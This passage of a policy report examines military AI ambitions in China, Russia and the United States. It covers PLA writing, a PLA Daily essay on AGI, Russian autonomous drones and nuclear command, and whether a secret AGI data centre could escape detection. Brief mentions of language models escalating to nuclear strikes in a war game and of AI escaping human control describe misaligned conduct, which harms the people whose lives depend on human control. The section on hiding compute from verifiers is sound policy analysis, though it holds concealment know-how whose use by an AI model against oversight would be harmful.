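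The main subject was the kill chain. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen it. In the journals, researchers worked on smaller problems such as recognising radar jamming, following ships, predicting an enemy drone's next move and keeping a swarm of drones from colliding. They also wrote about combining information from land, sea, air and space and sending it quickly enough to be useful.

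Logistics also came up often, especially in the official media. PLA units reported using AI to run warehouses, and several authors hoped to use it to predict when equipment would fail. One team suggested that humanoid robots might repair vehicles in the field and carry 3D printers to make the spare parts. The team admitted that the robots' power supply, movement and algorithm reliability were still problems.

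Chinese authors are frank about other obstacles as well:

- **Data.** The PLA lacks realistic data for training its systems, above all about underwater conditions and complex air combat. Researchers propose to collect more, to create artificial data and to design algorithms that need less.
- **People.** Officers may not know what to ask an AI system or when to distrust it. Some authors want standard courses and a library of worked examples.
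- **Errors.** A system might invent facts, or trap its users in an "information cocoon" in which they no longer notice other explanations.
- **Enemy action.** Opponents might feed false signals to Chinese AI, plant hidden access points in it, or attack the computing centres and power plants on which it depends.

Two authors predicted that AI would change the nature of the fog of war but not remove it, which is a much weaker claim than that AI would make China unbeatable.

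Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that AI was already speeding up Chinese kill chains or allowing groups of machines to fight together. They did find reports of AI in warehouses, training and simulation. The most impressive demonstration came in January 2026, when state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested a system that let one operator control more than 200 drones. The drones flew in formation and divided up tasks such as reconnaissance. It is hard to judge from a televised test how such a swarm would cope with jamming or enemy fire.

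The sample has weaknesses that matter for judging Chinese aims. The researchers started with some journals and added related ones, so they may have missed whole areas of work. They could read only the abstracts of some articles. The articles were also too recent for citations to show which were influential. Engineers who publish on target recognition may be advancing their own careers as much as following any plan of the high command.

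Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers paid little attention to AI systems escaping human control, to escalation or to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The researchers had good reason to look for these topics, since they belong to a RAND centre that studies the geopolitics of AGI. They could not tell whether the PLA writers were uninterested, thought civilians should handle such questions, or discussed them only in classified journals.

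### An essay on AGI in *PLA Daily*

One article, Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), does take up the missing subjects. *PLA Daily* printed the full-page essay on 21 January 2025 in its long-running series on intelligentized warfare. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng teach at the PLA's National Defense University, which trains its most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so his views deserve more attention than those of an unknown contributor.

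Rong and Hu expect AGI to do more than improve existing weapons. They expect it to react faster and know more than any person, and they think its greatest effect would come from speeding up science and technology. Their reasoning is similar to the argument for an intelligence explosion, but they do not predict one or claim that the owner of AGI would rule the world.

Their main worry about surprise attack is that AGI would favour the side that strikes first. If offence is much stronger than defence, even a country that wants only to protect itself may decide to attack first. AGI could reduce miscalculation by providing better intelligence, but it could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. The essay concludes that it is urgent to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary using it in a surprise strike.

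The paper describes a dilemma for deterrence. An AGI authorized to fire weapons on its own would frighten opponents, but people's lives would then depend on a machine with no stake in them. Requiring human permission would make the AGI much less frightening. Because nobody has experience with such systems, each side could also easily overestimate what the other has.

They are equally uneasy about whether people could supervise a powerful AGI at all, and cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. They also mention an experiment in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position. They credit it to Cornell University, but the researchers came from Stanford and several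 other institutions. According to the notes to the English translation, press reports often made the same mistake because Cornell hosts the website where the paper first appeared.

The mistake suggests that Rong and Hu were relying on press coverage. They describe no Chinese project, budget or timetable, and many of their paragraphs consist of questions. In an afterword, an editor warned that people who think they have gone 90% of the way to a new technology may have barely passed 10%. The article is good evidence that senior Chinese military thinkers had considered AGI by early 2025, and that the official newspaper was willing to print their concerns. It is weaker evidence that the military has an AGI programme, because the essay could have been written without one, and a general with a secret programme would have reasons not to write it.

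The translator found no follow-up in the PLA's later publications, which moved on to practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models. *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI technology as a tool for strengthening the army") (Sun, 2026) is typical of this practical approach. Sun advises a civilian automation society and does not speak officially for the military. He applies Xi's instructions about AI in manufacturing to the armed forces and treats AI as one important support for combat power.

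### Does Beijing want AGI?

The PLA might not need its own AGI programme if the Chinese state had one, but observers disagree about whether the state does. The best-known case that it does is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Johnson argues that the Communist Party wants both to make breakthroughs in general AI and to spread AI throughout the economy, and that these goals support each other. Breakthroughs would free China from foreign technology, while widespread use would pay for the research and make it popular.

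Johnson bases his case on a series of official steps. The government's 2017 AI plan included research on general AI models and theory. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore the unknown frontiers of AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries. Other local governments held competitions, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed several branches of AGI research. That month Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China had to seize the initiative in AI.

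Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, takes the opposite view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), an opinion piece in The Wire China. He argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first and that the story of a race is misleading. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer piece based on research he helped write, describes how American technology companies promoted that story in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies had an obvious interest in promoting it, since fear of China is a good argument against regulation. That interest doesn't make the story false, so it has to be judged on the evidence from China.

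Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, has examined that evidence and agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", and described an effort that runs from chips and computing centres to everyday applications. In an earlier analysis, he found that Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI and that the official account of Xi's April 2025 session with the Politburo did not mention it.

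Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of one Chinese term, 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "for general use", so the term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that is useful for many tasks. Today's chatbots already fit the second meaning. The word 通用 also has a more ordinary use in industrial policy. At a meeting in June 2025, China's industry ministry discussed "general" large models alongside models for particular industries. Johnson cites the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but "general" in that context most naturally means "not specialised".

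Rong and Hu avoided the problem in their essay by writing out the Chinese term once and then using the English abbreviation "AGI". An official who wanted to be equally clear could do the same.

Two of the documents Johnson cites show how much depends on the translation. One is a set of measures that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. According to Johnson, officials planned to explore "new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and AI with a physical body. The Chinese phrase he prints has no word for "toward", and it could equally mean new paths in general-purpose AI. The choice of research supports his reading, because people usually pursue these approaches when they think that ordinary language models will not reach human-level intelligence. But the measures also covered the use of this "general" AI in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars, under a plan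 that ran only until 2025. That was too soon for the city to expect to be using AGI. The officials probably used the term for both AGI and general-purpose AI without distinguishing them.

The other is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Johnson thinks it made "applied AGI" a benchmark of national modernisation, but the passages he quotes are about smart devices, AI agents, models for scientific research and companies built around AI, and none contains the term 通用人工智能. The plan also set targets for how widely people should use AI, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government could meet both targets without coming any closer to AGI, though it could pursue AGI at the same time.

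Another weakness of Johnson's argument is that it is hard to see what an official could say that would count against it. He treats the term's appearance in a document as evidence that Beijing wants AGI, but when the term is missing, as in Xi's 2018 speech, he says that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions anyway.

The institute in Beijing is much better evidence. Its task is to build general agents with the core human mental abilities, which is AGI under almost any definition, so the Chinese state supports AGI research. But Johnson has not shown that this research takes priority over adoption, or that it is large enough to amount to a national race.

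Some Chinese companies state their goals for AI more clearly than the government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's destination, and the head of Alibaba has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, who runs the AI company Z.ai, says he hopes to get there by building a model that acts in the world, learns from the results and changes itself. These companies may lack the computing power to achieve their goals. A leading Alibaba researcher has said that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much.

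Neither side in the dispute can say much about China's armed forces. Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he could not see what was happening in the defence sector. Johnson relies on evidence from ministries, cities, research institutes and companies, and says almost nothing about the PLA. If he is right, China's civilian government wants AGI for its economy and its international influence. Military-civil fusion could later give the PLA access to that AGI, but this alone would not show that the PLA had asked for it.

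### Grading China's military aims

Public evidence suggests that the Chinese military (PLA) is pursuing superiority. PLA doctrine describes how to defeat an opponent with better technology, and many of the PLA's requests are for ways to find American submarines or interfere with satellites. Its longest-term goal is to match or surpass the United States military by mid-century. Much of the other evidence shows the PLA adopting AI in translation software, warehouse systems and cameras at the gates of bases.

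This is the same grade as for the United States, but the evidence is weaker. The American grade is based on statutes and a signed policy memorandum, and the Chinese grade on doctrine, essays and purchase requests that outsiders can no longer look up. The PLA could be running a secret AGI project without it appearing in any of these sources. The mid-century goal does not settle the question either, because Xi set it before the recent leap in AI and would not necessarily have changed it in public.

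The PLA's interest in DeepSeek is evidence against a hidden bid for domination, because anyone can download DeepSeek's main models. The Pentagon's reliance on commercial models is similar evidence about the United States.

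## What the Russian military seeks and builds

The remark most often quoted in support of the claim is President Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Russia is the weakest of the three countries in AI, and most of what it has built since then is much less ambitious than his statement. Its best-documented military AI is used on cheap drones.

### Putin's remark to schoolchildren

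Putin was speaking in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, at an "open lesson" for the first day of the school year. Officials expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). The main theme was choosing a career. Putin began by saying that some countries had far more people and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed major advances to keep its sovereignty.

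Putin said that whoever "becomes the leader in this sphere will be the ruler of the world", as translated in Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly. According to GantNews, he said that if Russia took the lead, it would share its AI with the world as it already shared nuclear technology. Russia sells reactors abroad but keeps its warheads, so this promise was narrower than it sounded. Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side that lost its drones would have to surrender.

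Putin did not say who would rule the world, and a leader who feared that the Americans would lead in AI could have said the same thing. He announced no budget or project, and Russia had no national AI strategy for another two years. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some outlets interpreted his remarks as a Russian plan to conquer the world.

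In 2023 he compared AI to the invention of the nuclear bomb and warned against a Western monopoly. In April 2025 he was more specific about its military purpose, calling for "protected" Russian AI in automated command systems to help commanders run a war. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, quotes him speaking again about whoever masters the technology first.

### Strategy and institutions

The Russian government adopted its AI strategy, which runs to 2030, in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the strategy names the United States and China as the world leaders and does not present Russia as a competitor in frontier research. The government wants instead to apply AI throughout the economy and the state, often by adapting existing foreign models.

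The defence ministry has many organisations for this work. *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, describes the main ones as of late 2023. The Advanced Research Foundation, created in 2012, works on risky new technologies such as robot vehicles. More than 100 companies and institutes work with the armed forces at the Era Technopolis, a military research park founded in 2018. The ministry added a department for AI in 2021. Its innovation directorate coordinates a network of more than 1,200 organisations. RUSI doubts that the ministry can manage so many from the centre, especially given widespread corruption.

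The ministry also adopted a policy on AI weapons in July 2022. In *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West*, Bendett, who works at the American research organisation CNA, treats the policy as one of the guides to Russian plans. He finds that Russian military writers expect machines to replace people in combat eventually, but want humans firmly in control for now.

In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI by decree. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service, economic officials and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. They are supposed to secure Russian-made large language models, along with the computers, electronics and electricity to run them. This is the closest that Russia's published policy comes to frontier AI. A decree binds officials more tightly than a speech does, but Russia may not be able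 to carry out the task this one sets.

The ten-year armament programme, which lists the weapons Russia intends to develop, is secret. Putin said in June 2025 that it should bring AI into the forces on a large scale. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judges in *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* that unmanned systems are almost certainly one of the programme's priorities.

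### AI in the war against Ukraine

In December 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, for air, land and sea drones. By March 2026 it had five brigades, nine regiments and twelve separate battalions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*. A recruitment drive that January put unusual emphasis on candidates' quality, as Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) reports. The branch's best-known unit, Rubicon, targets the antennas and supply lines of Ukrainian drone crews and teaches its methods to other Russian units.

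The branch's deputy head has said that drones carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* explains how the Glaz/Groza software connects drones to the artillery. A drone pilot marks a target on the screen, and Glaz works out its coordinates. Groza then calculates how to aim the guns, and the pilot marks where the first shell lands so the crew can correct the next shot. The software has cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes. The calculation uses stored firing tables, so most of the gain comes from ordinary automation.

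AI plays a clearer part in the Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood whose first version cost about $300. Once an operator has locked on to a target, a simple vision program can keep following it if jamming cuts the radio link. The program tracks contrast and movement, and it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of the second version and about 400 Lancets, a comparable weapon that costs around $50,000.

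The V2U drone appears to choose targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists examined drones intercepted in October and November 2025 and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American computer for running AI, but no modem or other link to an operator. The V2U reportedly recognises objects with YOLOv5, free software that hobbyists also use. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

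CSIS cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. But V2Us from June and July still had modems, so a human could have intervened in May.

Russian companies have also promised much more than they delivered. In 2021, the drone maker Kronshtadt presented a large combat drone meant to command a swarm of up to ten small ones. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in battle, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Earlier that year, Russian military scholars admitted that their forces were 18 months to two years behind Ukraine in drone management software. Russia narrowed the overall drone gap in 2025 but achieved no decisive breakthrough, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment*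 (2026).

### Chips, computers, models and people

Russia's plans for computing power are the best reason to doubt that it could build AGI alone. The government wants to raise the country's computing power from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second, by 2030. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about a thousandth of that at the low precision common in AI training, so the target could amount to only about 1,000 H100s. If the government meant the high-precision arithmetic of scientific supercomputers, it would take between 15,000 and 30,000. Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre in 2024.

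Russia also depends on foreign chips. CSIS studied 705 AI-related components from captured or downed Russian drones and traced more than half to American companies, including 57% of the processors. Russia gets these components despite sanctions, partly through smuggling. A drone needs only one small computer, but a frontier model needs tens of thousands of top-end chips working together, and smuggling that many, along with a steady supply of spare parts, would be far harder.

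Russian developers mostly adapt models that foreign companies have released for download, such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. CSIS reports that the Russian military rates its AI for images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, and its language AI at 1 to 3. The weakness in language matters because today's frontier models were developed from language models. Russia remains critically dependent on foreign AI, although Putin said in November 2025 that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable", in a speech quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

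Russia is also short of people and money. Its universities produced 3,048 AI specialists in 2022, and the government wants 15,500 a year by 2030. Many computer experts left after the invasion of Ukraine. The government hopes companies will invest 850 billion roubles (about $11 billion) a year in AI by 2030. The Pentagon has requested roughly five times that amount for a single drone organisation in fiscal 2027.

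With these resources, a Russian bid for AGI is unlikely to succeed without outside help. Bendett expects Russia to rely on Chinese technology, but Chinese companies are themselves short of computing power, and Beijing would have little reason to give a neighbour the means to dominate it. Russian spies might instead steal a finished model. Russia would then not have to train one, but it would still need a great many chips to run enough copies for an intelligence explosion. This argument would be weaker if researchers found a way to build AGI with very little computing power, or if Russia had large secret data centres.

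### Nuclear weapons and the "Dead Hand"

Even if Russia cannot build AGI, it might try to stop a country that could. It has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, counting retired ones, and its agents could sabotage data centres or the power stations that supply them. Falling behind could also make its leaders take more risks. According to RUSI, Putin has consistently described technological progress as a matter of succeeding or being annihilated. Bendett warns that Moscow may accept more danger in how it uses AI as it feels more vulnerable.

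The Soviet Union reacted to a similar fear by building Perimeter, a system known in the West as the "Dead Hand". In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that American missiles could kill them before they had time to order retaliation. Perimeter went into service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who had worked on it, later helped to make its workings public:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on, giving it permission in advance.
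2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military's high command still work.
4. If it has detected explosions and cannot reach the high command, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers can then fire special rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

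Perimeter is semi-automatic because people act at the beginning and the end. Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, since leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether an alarm was false. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. Perimeter also made the decision to launch nuclear weapons depend partly on sensors. If a Russian government expected a rival's AI to find or disable its missiles, it might automate more of that decision. Bendett thinks Russia is likely to use AI in nuclear command, and Defense One (2021) had already reported a similar suggestion. That use could range from sorting radar data to recommending a launch.

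Putin has acknowledged the danger of replacing human judgment with AI. At the annual Valdai forum on 1 October 2026, he recalled that a warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983, and that the Soviet officer on duty, Petrov, correctly suspected a fault. Putin said things might have turned out differently with AI in Petrov's place, according to the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. In the same speech, he predicted that algorithms would take on more and more responsibility, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports.

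### Moscow's reaction to "Super Intelligence"

Eleven days later, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov criticised the US government's new name for AI. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him calling it a departure from "human-centeredness", by which he meant that people should keep control of important decisions and AI should benefit humanity. He said the change fitted Washington's wider effort to strengthen its technological dominance, and complained that technology was becoming concentrated in a few states and corporations.

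In a longer version from the Russian news agency Prime, Alimov says Russia instead wants equal access to technology, respect for each state's sovereignty, cooperation on open-source models and resistance to "technological colonialism". This position suits a country that builds its AI on other people's open models and would suffer if they stopped releasing them. Alimov's concern about human control is also hard to reconcile with the V2U. Still, he had treated the renaming as part of a bid for dominance, although the Pentagon's AI programmes did not change with it.

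### How high Russia aims

Russia is adopting AI wherever it can and pursuing superiority in a few areas, chiefly drones and their targeting software. Its ambitions are narrower than those of the United States or China. It wants to beat Ukraine and make up for its weaknesses against Western armies.

No public evidence suggests that the Russian military is trying to build AGI. A secret programme is less of a worry in Russia than in China, because it would need chips that Russia cannot make and struggles to buy. There would be reason to reconsider if China agreed to supply tens of thousands of advanced chips, or if Russia set a computing target many times larger than one exaflop.

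## Could a secret military programme stay hidden?

A secret military AGI programme might not appear in any published document, but outsiders can still ask what it would need and who would notice. With current methods, it would need advanced chips, electricity, large buildings with heavy cooling, researchers and a lot of money.

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gives a sense of the scale. *Colossus 2* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, estimates that the site has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its computers need 946 megawatts (MW), more than the roughly 800 MW that the whole city of San Diego draws on average. The site cost $35.8 billion.

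### What a programme would need

Few companies can make the chips, so buying them usually leaves records. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Using Epoch AI's data, they find that outsiders can link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further investigation would identify much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for, which is roughly the number a secret copy of Colossus 2 would need.

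Smugglers have already moved chips on that scale, though not to one place. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so outsiders know a lot about the trade but much less about where the chips went.

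Supplying a data centre with electricity also leaves evidence in utility contracts, new power lines and permits. Colossus 2 gets some of its power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. A data centre also draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too, and an investigator would need the utility's records to see the pattern.

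A military could power a secret data centre without using the grid. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. A naval power plant could therefore run a site of that size, though not one as large as Colossus 2.

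Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment for removing it usually stands outdoors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the computers of a 10 MW site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which is small enough that it would not normally have a row of cooling towers. They cite a test in which Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment at a 1 MW site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container. For large sites, satellite images also provide an independent check on company publications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying on those publications alone.

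Leading AI companies employ thousands of people, although DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 when its models became famous in early 2025. Foreign spies might notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing or took jobs they could not describe. Missing papers would be a weaker clue than they once were, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. Leaks are a more direct risk, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says they become more likely as more people learn of a project and as its importance grows. If AI systems took over part of the research, fewer people would have to know.

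Spending on the scale of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide. The US government publishes only totals for its intelligence spending, which exceeds $100 billion a year, and one such site would take up about a third of that. It would also have taken up a seventh of China's official defence budget for 2025, which was about $250 billion and for which the government publishes few details. For Russia, the same site would cost more than three times what the government hopes companies will invest in AI each year by 2030. A site costing a few billion dollars would be much easier to hide in the American or Chinese budget.

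### Could each country hide a Colossus 2?

The 946 MW covers only the computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally assumes that cooling and other equipment raise a site's peak demand by 20% to 40%. Colossus 2 would then need 1,100 to 1,300 MW at peak, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI expects its figures for the computers' power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

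Running at that level all year, the site would use 10 to 12 terawatt-hours. That is about 0.25% of the electricity generated in the United States, 0.1% in China and just under 1% in Russia. National statistics would not reveal the site in any of the three countries, so detection would depend on what people could see locally or from space.

Regulators, neighbours and journalists in the United States would probably notice the construction of a huge data centre. The government could withhold the paperwork if it built on a military base, but China and Russia would still see the cooling equipment by satellite. The government would have a better chance of hiding the building's purpose, because another huge American data centre would hardly look unusual. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, run for Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 MW of power for computing.

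China could keep more of the paperwork from the public, since the state owns the main grid companies and controls the press, but it would struggle to get enough good chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 MW to provide the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At that efficiency, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2,300 MW, making the site even more conspicuous. Huawei could not easily make up for the shortage of chips by smuggling memory. Epoch AI estimates that even with ten times China's own 2028 supply of usable memory, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

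Foreign governments may still miss large Chinese projects for a time. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* describes a Bloomberg investigation of plans to install 115,000 Nvidia chips at data centres in Xinjiang. None of Bloomberg's sources familiar with American investigations into chip smuggling knew about the construction. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found no direct evidence that anyone was buying the chips centrally. The case shows that officials can overlook a building project that journalists can find, but it does not show that China had hidden 100,000 working chips there.

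Russia could probably supply the electricity. Its largest Siberian aluminium smelters each draw more than 1,000 MW, and a data centre next to one would have a plausible reason for heavy power lines. But 1.1 million H100-equivalents is about a thousand times the lower reading of Russia's national computing target for 2030, and Russia could not get most of those chips without a foreign supplier.

### The secrecy of the Manhattan Project

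The programme that built the first atomic bombs cost $2 billion, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The American public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Newspapers helped keep the secret. In June 1943, the head of the US Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*.

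Foreign governments varied widely in how much they knew about the Manhattan Project. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Energy Department, reports that rumours reached both Germany and Japan, and that German physicists suspected a British or American bomb project. No German or Japanese spy infiltrated the project. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is poor evidence of what it knew, since its officials might have received information and not believed it.

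Soviet intelligence heard in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing an atomic bomb, almost a year before the US Army created the district that ran the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin after noticing that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly become scarce. Three Soviet spies later worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory at the same time without knowing about one another. The US Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) estimates that espionage brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

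American security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which information about the atomic bomb project reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Yet in 1944 officials still believed they had stopped any substantial amount from reaching foreign spies (Aftergood, 2014). A government running a secret AI programme could be just as wrong about who knew of its work.

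The Manhattan Project suggests that a government can hide a huge programme from its own public more easily than from a determined rival. Satellites and the commercial chip trade now make such a programme harder to hide. But a modern military could hide its work among hundreds of ordinary data centres, whereas in the 1940s there were no private uranium plants across the country to provide similar cover.

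### Ways round detection

The simplest way for a military to hide a programme would be to rent part of one of those data centres under a classified contract. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the computers at Colossus 2, and satellite images cannot show which customer is using which machines or what for. The military would still have to keep the company's staff quiet, and other customers might wonder why there was less capacity for sale.

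A state could also wait for a company to finish a system and then take it. The company's own government might seize the model by law or by force, without first building anything that satellites could spot. A foreign government could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which fit on a few storage drives. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could build and protect a national superintelligence programme. Its researchers heard from officials and data-centre operators that someone had attacked a leading American technology company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. The researchers did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the story.

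Thieves may not have to break into a building to steal a model. According to Lawfare, several companies rent space side by side in more than 90% of public data centres, so an American company could be training a model inches from a Chinese tenant's machines. A thief would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale.

A state could also split the work among many small sites. A hundred sites of about 1 MW each could together hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and each might look like an ordinary commercial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes the growing success of training across multiple sites as a challenge for inspectors. But communication between chips would be slower, and any of the hundred leases, power supplies and maintenance crews could lead to a leak.

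Better training methods would make a secret programme easier to hide, because the same result would take fewer chips. Rivals working in the open would benefit from most of these advances too, so a secret laboratory with a tenth of their computing power would probably stay behind unless it found a method they lacked. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI would require. If the amount is modest, a well-hidden laboratory might build AGI without operating a site that satellites could identify.

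### How much computing could stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, are mostly detectable if their owners don't try to hide them. If the owners do try, the two researchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding a site of 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

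A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be small by current standards but not trivial. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus 1 held the world record with that much computing power in September 2024, and that the record has doubled every seven months since the site opened. Public tracking also has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates in *AI data centers* that its list of 86 sites covers 44% of the world's AI computing.

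Putting a secret data centre under the sea would probably not help to hide it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that cables could deliver enough power and seawater could cool the chips, but that repairs would be a severe problem. Technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace parts by hand. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or sites on land disguised as other industries, a likelier way to hide a data centre.

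The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI computing China could hide if it and the United States agreed to slow AI development. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be between 20,000 and 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces it competently, and the group says it remains very uncertain. No such agreement exists today, and hiding chips is probably easier without one.

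A secret site as large as Colossus 2 is therefore unlikely in any of the three countries. A hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents is more plausible, especially in China, and military work inside a commercial data centre would be even harder to detect. These possibilities limit confidence in the grades below, but they are not evidence for higher grades.

| Country | Best public evidence | Grade supported | What remains unseen |
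|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The AGI provision of the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI memorandum, and budget requests and contracts | Pursuit of superiority, with much ordinary adoption | The memorandum's classified annex, secret budget lines, and classified work in commercial data centres |
| China | Doctrine on intelligentized warfare, military journals, and more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests from 2023 and 2024 | Pursuit of superiority, on weaker evidence than for the United States | Classified plans, which purchases led to working systems, and who uses many of the smuggled chips |
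| Russia | Drones and software used in Ukraine, components from captured drones, and the national AI strategy | Adoption, with pursuit of superiority in a few areas, chiefly drones | The secret ten-year armament programme, and any access to stolen models or foreign computing power |

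## How a lead in AI could become a military lead

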